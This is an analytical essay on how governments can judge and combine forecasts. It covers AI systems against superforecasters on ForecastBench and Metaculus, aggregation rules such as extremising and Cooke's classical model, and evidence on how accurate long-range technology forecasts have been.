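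Scoring only weakly discourages exaggeration. A researcher who believes that a breakthrough has a 20% chance, but announces 50%, worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.09. The exaggeration could help her win a grant years before she learns her score.

Excluding people who have a stake in a technology doesn't reliably make assessments more accurate. The Science Research Council chose Lighthill because he had no stake in AI, and he was wrong about general-purpose programs. ALPAC had two members who had worked on machine translation, and it judged the state of the field correctly. A government would probably do better to record everyone's interests and report the answers of those with and without a stake separately. The minister could then worry less about interests if the two groups agree, and ask why if they don't.

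### AI systems on ForecastBench

If past accuracy is a better guide than reputation, there is no obvious reason why a forecaster has to be human. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench to compare AI systems with people. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, in which the organisers released 1,000 questions every two weeks about events that had not yet happened, so no system could have memorised the answers. They took "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and generated "dataset questions" automatically from data such as share prices and counts of protests.

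In 2024 the institute gave 200 of the questions to superforecasters and members of the public. The superforecasters clearly beat the best AI model, which did about as well as the public's median forecast. The gap has since nearly closed. By early 2026, outside teams' systems ranked second and third behind the superforecasters, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

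In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind.

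ForecastBench now reports scores on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50. In April, superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. By 11 August, Cassi's system had 76.6 and the superforecasters had 75.6. The superforecasters had made all their forecasts on a single occasion in July 2024, and their score fell because the organisers rescale it as the pool of questions gets harder, not because they had become less accurate.

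These August figures come from *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis that also shows how much scores on the market questions depend on seeing the market price. The organisers showed every forecaster the price from ten days before the forecasts were due, and copying that price would have scored about 70.9. Of 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably did better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The institute's basic AI models scored 68.1 with the price and only 51.5 without it, which is little better than always answering 50%.

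This matters for a ministry because its questions usually have no market price. AI systems also do very well on dataset questions without a market price, but those come with a long series of past figures. A ministry is most likely to ask questions that have neither a price nor such a series, like the one about AI systems directing experiments in public laboratories, and ForecastBench provides the least evidence about these.

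### Good Judgment's reply and the Metaculus comparisons

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared eight days after the institute's announcement. It mainly objects that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although the Good Judgment Project had found that teams do better. These are fair criticisms. The institute had warned that the comparison was becoming less reliable, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

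Good Judgment's other evidence, a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, is weaker. An AI system in the test only matched the market. Superforecasters gave a September 2025 cut a 100% chance, compared with the little over 90% implied by the market, and the cut happened. But if the market was at 92%, the market's Brier score was only 0.006 worse than the superforecasters' score. One correct forecast of 100% also can't show whether such confidence is usually justified.

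Metaculus's tournaments avoid most of these problems because its professional forecasters (Pros) answer the same new questions as the AI systems (bots). Metaculus let the Pros see and discuss each other's forecasts in at least one earlier season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores of a team of the best bots against the Pros, where zero means they did equally well.

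| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score is logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 roughly means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability of 65% when the Pros gave it 80%, while −0.26 means there was almost no difference. Judging from its reported p-value of 0.935, the summer result has a margin of error of about six points either way, so either side could be modestly ahead, but a gap as large as those of 2025 is very unlikely.

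Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence that the Pros were beating the bots "by a large margin". That was true of the results published by July, but in September Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) reported that the gap had nearly closed.

The best individual humans are still ahead of the bots. In the summer, four Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Selection also matters for bots, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08, much worse than the team of the best ten.

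The Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, was still running on 20 August 2026, when bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports this in *Tetlock Among the Machines* and compares such results to exhibition matches. He thinks AI's main advantage is speed, since a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions.

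That is a fair summary for short, well-specified questions, but governments often need conditional forecasts, such as how much sooner automated laboratories will spread if a ministry pays for ten of them. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at such questions, and that the experts he consulted still thought them worse than top superforecasters.

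Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because nobody sees what would have happened without the policy. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what happens.

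## How separate judgments should be combined

A government that has chosen its forecasters, human or AI, still has to combine their answers into one. Suppose the science ministry asks five people how likely it is that AI systems will direct most experiments in the country's public laboratories by the end of 2031, and they answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. The ministry could report anything from 5.5% to 21%, depending on how it combines these answers.

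### A negotiated text or a numerical rule

If the five sat on a committee, they would look for a sentence they could all sign, such as "unlikely by 2031, but the ministry should prepare for it". Such a sentence can include reasons and advice, which an average can't, but it hides the five numbers. Negotiation also weights the members unequally, because someone who refuses to sign has more influence than someone who goes along with the draft, and nobody outside the room knows the weights.

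When a numerical rule combines forecasts, the weights are public, so anyone who has the forecasts can leave one out and see how much the result changes. But the rule uses only the numbers, so the result is the same whether a 60% forecast comes from someone who runs an automated laboratory or from someone who misread the question.

### The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds

The mean of the five forecasts is 21% and the median is 10%. The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 60% becomes 1.5 and 2% becomes about 0.02. The organiser takes the logarithm of each person's odds, averages the logarithms, and converts the average, L, back into a probability:

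L = (1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

combined probability = 1/(1 + e^(−L))

The five log-odds are −3.89, −2.94, −2.20, −0.85 and 0.41. Their average is −1.90, or 13%.

The rules differ most in how they treat extreme answers, as this table shows.

| Rule | Original forecasts | If the 60% were 95% | If the 2% were 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21% | 28% | 21% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13% | 20% | 5% |

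The median ignores how far the other answers are from the middle one. This limits the influence of a crank or a lobbyist on the ministry's estimate, but also that of the one person who knows something. The geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny probabilities, and a single forecast of zero makes the result zero.

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give probabilities of 1% and 10%, when you don't know which to trust. The mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the mean is correct. But experts who disagree are often both somewhat wrong, and then their errors matter more.

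Random errors near the ends of the probability scale pull the mean towards 50%, because someone who ought to say 2% can easily say 20% by mistake but can't say −16%. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, measured this effect using Good Judgment Project questions that were open for up to 180 days. For untrained people forecasting a month ahead, averaging cancelled enough random error to improve the Brier score by about 0.07, but the pull towards 50% and some lost information worsened it by 0.02. Averaging on a scale much like log-odds removed the pull almost entirely. Medians also reduce it, and improved accuracy in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

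### Why extremising helped on short questions

Extremising usually means multiplying the average log-odds by a number a greater than 1. With a = 1.5, the ministry's average of −1.90 becomes −2.84, a probability of 5.5%. This is lower than three of the five forecasts, so it needs a good justification.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example in which two experts forecast whether a coin of unknown bias will land heads tomorrow. Each has seen one test flip, which came up heads, and each puts the probability at two-thirds. The combined forecast should be two-thirds if they saw the same flip, but three-quarters if they saw different flips, because together they have then seen two heads. Multiplying the log-odds of two-thirds by about 1.6 turns it into three-quarters.

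Forecasters know that they have only part of the evidence, so they keep their probabilities closer to 50%, and averaging preserves all that caution. According to *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, this affects the mean, the median and the average of log-odds. The paper's other reason for moving a combined forecast away from 50% is random error, which mainly affects the mean. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, turned this adjustment into a formula with one parameter, using forecasts from over 1,300 experts. In theory, a small adjustment is more likely to help than to harm (*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014)).

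Short geopolitical questions suited this adjustment because news comes out as an election or a treaty deadline approaches, and different people notice different pieces of it. A less flattering explanation is also possible. Most governments don't fall and most wars don't start within a few months, so forecasts of 13% for such events are often too high, and lowering them to 5.5% amounts to betting on the status quo.

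### When extremising makes the error worse

Let T be the log-odds that an unbiased person with all five forecasters' evidence would give. The ministry's group has a negative L. If T is higher than L, the group is too low, and its error is T − L. After extremising, the error is

T − aL = (T − L) + (a − 1)|L|.

So the error always grows, here by 0.5 × 1.90 = 0.95. This can happen even when the group is on the right side of 50%. Moving from 13% to 5.5% improves the expected Brier score only if the right probability is below about 9%, the midpoint. If it is 30%, the avoidable part of the expected score doubles, from 0.029 to 0.060.

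The usual formula is flawed partly because it pushes forecasts away from 50%, an arbitrary starting point. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue that the push should start from the base rate, the probability everyone would give without any special evidence. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) likewise points out that if it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast is 30%, the correction should raise the forecast.

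If B is the log-odds of the base rate, the formula becomes B + a(L − B). Suppose the ministry thinks that changes as large as this one happen 5% of the time. The group's 13% is above that rate, which suggests that something unusual is going on, so the same multiplier of 1.5 raises the forecast to 20% instead of lowering it to 5.5%. However, there is no agreed base rate for AI taking over laboratories.

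Shared evidence also weakens the case for moving the average forecast away from 50%. In an example based on one from Lichtendahl and colleagues, two experts forecast whether a borrower will default. Both start from 50%, and each has seen two earlier borrowers. One saw two defaults and says 75%, and the other saw one default and says 50%, so the average is 62.5%. If they saw four different borrowers, three defaulted and the right forecast is 67%. If they saw one borrower in common, two out of three defaulted and the right forecast is 60%, so the ministry should move the average towards 50%. Experts who trained in the same departments and read the same papers are probably closer to the second situation.

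Satopää and colleagues similarly found that forecasters had little separate information to merge when the outcome was far off, and they recommend giving everyone relevant base rates and averaging the answers. For superforecasters, averaging did about as well as any other method except shortly before the outcome. The longest forecasts in these comparisons were made only about two months ahead, which is very short for technology foresight.

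If a group has been too cautious, its forecasts need a shift rather than a stretch. The superforecasters who did not expect AI to beat them on ForecastBench until 2028 may be such a group. If a group's log-odds on settled questions of this kind had been too low by 1 on average, adding 1 would turn the ministry's 13% into 29%. Satopää and colleagues tested a method that estimates both a shift and a stretch from past results. It performed very well, but it sometimes added random error to the longer forecasts.

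I would hesitate to write a shift into a ministry's rules, because it requires a record of many settled questions on the same subject. Forecasters recently embarrassed by low forecasts may also have raised their estimates already, so the ministry would be correcting the same mistake twice. RAND's panels of 1964 were mostly too optimistic about dates, so a shift learned from one field could easily be wrong in another. Without a good record, the ministry should at least not extremise. If the group's estimates are too low, the mean's pull towards 50%, usually a fault, may even help.

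### Cooke's classical model

A different approach gives more weight to people who have shown that they can judge how much they know. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known version, called the classical model. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

Experts answer the client's questions and a set of test questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, the expert gives three figures that she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

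The calibration score measures how well they do. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. If sₖ is the share of the N true values that fell in bin k, and pₖ is the share that should have, the analyst calculates

D = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ).

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

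An expert's information score is higher when their ranges are narrower. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's figures and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. The score is the average of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ) over all questions, where rₖ is the share of the extended interval that the expert's bin k takes up.

An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her information score, or zero if her calibration is below a cut-off. In an invented example, a panel answers ten test questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

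| Expert | True values in each bin | Calibration | Usual 5%, 50% and 95% figures | Information | Weight before any cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 20, 50, 80 | 0.23 | 61% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 40, 50, 60 | 1.15 | 38% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 40, 50, 60 | 1.15 | 1% |

Expert B's ranges should have missed one answer in ten and missed four, but B still gets 38% of the weight because the ranges are narrow. Expert C missed two more than B and gets almost no weight. The analyst then tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined panel the best score on the test questions. In about a third of the 33 studies examined in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), this procedure gave one expert all the weight.

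The analyst uses these weights to combine the experts' whole distributions, not just their medians. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200, whether or not the analysts weighted the experts by performance.

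The ministry's five probabilities can also be weighted. If the forecaster who gave 30% did best on the tests and got half the weight, with an eighth for each of the others, the mean would rise from 21% to 25%. If the forecaster who gave 5% did best and got half the weight, the mean would fall to 15%.

### Does performance weighting beat equal weights?

In the first large comparison, weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison used the method's own score on the same test questions that had set the weights, which gave performance weighting an unfair advantage.

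A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the questions and score the panel on the rest. Colson and Cooke review the early attempts, which had conflicting results. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none in 40.

Most of these attempts removed one question at a time, which biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert always gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another always gives it 20%. The coin has landed heads and tails equally often, so the experts have equal weight. If the analyst removes one tail from the record, the first expert gets four times the second's weight. The panel then gives tails only a 32% chance, and the analyst scores that forecast against the tail that was removed.

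Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using every possible selection of 80% of the questions. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42. The combined score was 1.63 times as high on average.

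This is strong evidence that the weights improve the score, but the whole gain came from narrower ranges. Performance weights gave slightly worse calibration, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Both are near the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated panel would average, though a test on two or three questions can't detect much. A government that mainly fears overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

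The effect on the accuracy of a single best estimate was smaller. Averaging the experts' middle figures gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining their distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. So most of the improvement came from combining distributions. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%.

The weights given to experts can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts, eight received some weight in at least one of the 560 ways of splitting the questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten test questions are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

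Cooke and colleagues reply that experts do differ in skill. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times to see what the panels would look like if the differences were luck. Real panels differed from shuffled ones far more than chance would explain, although luck might account for the differences in about a fifth of the real panels. This rebuts the claim that all experts are equally good, but it doesn't show that ten questions can identify the best expert.

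Calleo's newer criticism is that the calibration score assumes the test questions are independent, when they often aren't. If a ministry tested its experts with ten questions about AI benchmark results in the same year, one surprisingly good model could make all ten answers higher than expected, and a well-calibrated expert would appear poorly calibrated. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

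It is still unclear whether skill on test questions carries over to the clients' own questions. Nearly all this evidence compares performance on one set of test questions with performance on another, because the true answers to the clients' questions rarely become known. For a forecast about 2035, the test questions would have to be about the present or the next year or two.

Performance weighting seems most useful when some panel members may be unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested this on panels of language models and found that equal weights were competitive when every model was strong, while Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when some were unreliable. A ministry that has already tested its forecasters before choosing them probably has little to gain from weighting them as well.

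### When one number misleads

Averaging experts' judgments can produce a position that none of them holds. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Combining their distributions avoids this, but only if the client sees the whole distribution, because its middle still falls in the gap between the two ranges.

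The ministry's five forecasters might be in a similar position. Suppose the three low forecasters expect the law to keep requiring a researcher to approve each experiment, and the two high ones expect parliament to drop the requirement. The low group averages about 6% and the high group 45%. The overall mean of 21% is then a sensible forecast only if the law has about a 40% chance of changing. The ministry may know much more about that chance than the forecasters do, and may even be drafting the bill. Two forecasts, one for each legal outcome, with the reason they differ, would be far more useful than any average.

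The median can also mislead when a panel splits into two camps, because one member can determine which camp it falls in. If the person who said 10% fell ill and their replacement said 45%, the median would jump from 10% to 30%. A minister who saw only the medians might think the outlook had changed.

The ministry should publish all five forecasts without names, with a short reason for each. A minister could then pick the number she likes, but she could do the same with averages, since respectable methods give both 5.5% and 21%. Choosing the averaging method before the forecasts come in would prevent her from picking between averages, and publishing the individual forecasts would let outsiders check the calculation. A more serious concern is that in a panel of five, colleagues may recognise who wrote a forecast, which could make people more cautious. A larger panel would reduce this risk.

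However, a narrow spread of judgments is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined 40 panels with 698 experts and found that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues about what was plausible tended to be the better ones in panels that were well calibrated overall, but the worse ones in badly calibrated panels.

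## Whether forecasts ten or more years ahead are worth asking for

Most carefully scored forecasts looked a few months ahead, and very few looked beyond two years. Governments often need to look further. A laboratory that a ministry automates in 2027 may still be running in 2045, and Japan's latest survey covered developments up to 2055. Forecasting researchers disagree about whether anyone's judgement is useful that far ahead.

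Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, call the two sides of the debate over long-range forecasting sceptics and meliorists. Sceptics think small accidents accumulate until expert knowledge no longer improves a forecast. Meliorists agree that accuracy declines over longer periods, but think the rate varies by subject, so that some slow-moving things stay predictable for decades. Many government planners side with the sceptics in practice. They describe several futures, give none a probability, and look for a policy that would work tolerably well in all of them.

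### How old technology forecasts turned out

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts from industry and universities rate each forecast on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). About 45 of the 100 had an average rating of 2 or better, which Albright counted as accurate. Business computers and cheap worldwide communication were among the best forecasts, and human hibernation was among the worst. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. Albright suggests that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so Kahn and Wiener could extend a trend.

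Whether 45% is a good result depends on how confident they were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, with odds equivalent to probabilities between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, infers that they gave every item on the main list a probability above 83%. If they gave each item a 90% chance, their average Brier score was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

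*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy, using forecasts from government documents and other publications. Only the method and the forecast horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were the most accurate, and forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate than those with longer ones. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. Events happened before the predicted year as often as after it, whereas most of the predicted dates in RAND's 1964 study were far too early.

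This rule is strict, though not especially so for long forecasts, because the window widens with the horizon. The middle half of the answers from RAND's panels ran from two-thirds to five-thirds of the median horizon, which is wider than the window Fye and colleagues allowed. If the true dates had been spread like the experts' answers, fewer than half of the panels' median dates would have met the rule.

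Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a much more favorable result. They took 81 forecasts about land warfare in or around 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and had ten senior civilian scientists from the US Army judge them. A technology counted if anyone in the world had successfully tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally, and the assessors could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76. Information technologies, such as sensors, averaged 0.87, and physical ones, such as guns and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

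The figures in these two studies conflict less than they appear to. Suppose someone forecast in 1996 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2001. Kott and Perconti's assessors would call the forecast entirely true. Under the 30% rule it would fail, because the weapon had to appear between 2013 and 2027. Forecasts can even get credit under Kott and Perconti's rule for things that already existed. One 1996 forecast in their study was that a cruise missile would be stealthy, but the US Air Force already had such a missile.

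They also give a figure of 89%, which counts every forecast that pointed to a field where research had advanced and was still active. That test is lenient, since nuclear fusion would have passed it in every decade since the 1950s. They acknowledge a bigger problem, which is that they did not count the important technologies nobody had forecast, probably the ones a defence ministry fears most.

All three studies found that forecasts about computing or information did better than others. This is mildly encouraging for anyone forecasting AI, but the price of computing is easier to predict than what programs will be able to do with it. For example, RAND's panel wrongly expected a machine to score above 150 on IQ tests by 1990.

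### Why the old forecasts settle so little

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for a study without serious flaws that had scored a large and varied set of forecasts looking ten or more years ahead, and found none.

Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. RAND's forecast of "general immunisation" against bacteria and viruses could mean one vaccine against everything, which doesn't exist, or widely available vaccines against several common diseases, which do. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easier to check (the actual figure was about 370). But even a precise forecast can be hard to check. For a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would pass a million people by 2000, Muehlhauser's researchers had to guess from figures for other years.

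Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and there is usually no baseline to compare their forecasts with. Few organisers planned to check the answers, so forecasters had little reason to try hard.

Muehlhauser's last relevant objection is that researchers can't credit a method with greater accuracy if people used different methods on different questions. Quantitative methods may have done best in the 2013 study because people use them where good data already exist, and those subjects may be easier to forecast. Muehlhauser's employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, paid for a follow-up study of long-range forecasts. That study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which led to some odd assessments, and Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

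The realisation rate of about 70% in Japan's surveys has most of the same faults. A ministry can't find out how good long-range forecasts are by averaging the published success rates, which mostly reflect how generous the assessors were. These faults don't show that long-range forecasts are usually bad.

The Good Judgment Project provides a little evidence, though its longest questions stayed open for just over a year. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, an annotated version of the 2019 review, reports that about 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at picking the more likely outcome. Superforecasters were well above chance, and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Their accuracy might therefore decline slowly over longer periods, but ten years is a long way to extrapolate from one.

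### Experts against trend lines

A ministry may not need experts to make a long-range forecast of something with a good series of past figures. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng and colleagues, 2021) tested experts' forecasts for six energy technologies, and those of simple models, against actual costs in 2019.

The models extend the past in one of two ways. Under Moore's law, as they use the term, the cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage every time total production doubles:

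cost = C₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

Here Q is the total number of units ever produced, C₀ and Q₀ are the cost and total production at the start, and b sets how fast the cost falls. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, three doublings reduce it to 0.8³, or 51%, of its starting value.

The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a research centre involved in the work. Nearly all the forecasts, from both experts and models, underestimated how fast costs would fall. The experts' ranges were also too narrow, as experts' ranges often are.

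This comparison is fairer than most because both sides forecast the same quantities. But the longest forecasts covered ten years, and the costs of different energy technologies tend to move together, so six technologies amount to fewer than six independent tests. The researchers warn against concluding that models usually beat experts. A model also needs data, which a new technology doesn't have.

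Experts may still be useful for new technologies if the organiser asks them about the present, which they can judge well, and bases the forecast on past data. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. The analyst then looks up how fast costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. In a check on wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%.

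### Political forecasts after 25 years

The best test of long-range probability forecasts used political questions. Tetlock and colleagues asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to set off a nuclear test explosion and then declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to borders, including secessions. Some participants specialised in the subject of the question, and the rest were well-educated generalists. The researchers could not score all the 25-year forecasts until 2022.

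The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The baseline forecast gives every country the same probability, equal to how often such changes actually happened. Nobody could have known that figure in advance, so the baseline is hard to beat.

| Subject and horizon | Specialists | Generalists | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
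| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The specialists on nuclear weapons gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years, and 9% to those that did not. That is impressive, especially as they spent only about a minute on each country. On borders, specialists were no better than generalists, and accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast as it did for nuclear weapons, but both groups still beat the baseline slightly at 25 years. A few years earlier, Tetlock had written that there was no evidence of anyone predicting politics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". This study provides some evidence, though not a lot, that people can.

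Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, changed their nuclear status, and two of them count twice because both groups answered questions about them. The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, but technology often changes faster. Wise found that predictions of no change in American technology were no more accurate than predictions of change, so forecasters would not have scored well there just by predicting no change.

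The study also shows that a good score on a forecast of a rare catastrophe means little. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the generalists put it at 18%. The specialists scored better because it didn't happen. A single nuclear attack would have reversed the ranking, and nobody knows how close the world came to one. For the same reason, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions about AI can't yet show whose view of its long-run dangers is right.

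A client can easily catch one mistake in the answers, which is to raise the probability too little as the period gets longer. If a risk is steady, a 10% chance over five years becomes 19% over ten and 41% over 25, since 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. Most people who started at 10% or higher gave later figures that were too low by this formula. They might have had a reason to expect the risk to fall, but a ministry that asks for forecasts to several dates can at least ask what that reason was.

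### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check yet

A forecaster who gives a probability for 2045 may have retired before anyone scores it. Organisers have tried to avoid this delay by scoring forecasters against other people's judgements.

Asking forecasters to predict what judges will decide can make a vague question precise, but the forecasters still have to wait for the verdict. Metaculus once asked whether certain companies' "low-energy nuclear reaction" technologies would prove effective before 2019. Two named people were to decide whether the evidence was fairly convincing. If the two disagreed, three physicists would vote.

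Another version removes the wait by asking one group to predict the median answer that a second group will give about 2045, and scoring the first group as soon as the second has answered. If people in the first group expect the second to be careful and well informed, their best guess at its answer should be close to their own estimate of the truth. But the scoring rule discourages people from using knowledge that the second group lacks. A researcher who has seen an unpublished result and believes 40%, but expects the second group to say 5%, will score best by answering 5%. Delphi respondents may also feel some pressure to conform, but they aren't scored on whether they do.

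LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI, combined the two ideas in 2025. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked its members what percentage of them would then choose each description as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

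That is a different claim. titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens. She also expects 20% to choose it if it doesn't, because some people are easily impressed. The share she should expect is

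0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

So an expert who believed 23% should have answered 36%. More worryingly, an expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance, while one who trusted the panel completely would believe 23%. Readers can't tell from the published figure which of these beliefs an answer reflects. Some respondents probably answered the simpler question anyway, and at least one superforecaster admitted doing so.

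The institute corrected its wording but also gave a reasonable defense of the question. It argued that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so it could never score a direct answer. The problem affected one of 18 questions and didn't overturn the report's main findings, but that question was the closest to what most readers wanted to know.

titotal's remedy is to ask more questions. Experts would first give their own probability of rapid progress, which nobody would score. They would then predict the panel's most common answer, and say what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really was rapid. A client could then see how far each expert's forecast about the panel depended on her view of AI and how far on her view of her colleagues. This makes a long survey longer, but a ministry that pays for a forecast about AI should not have to guess whether it has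 bought one.

### The case for scenarios without probabilities

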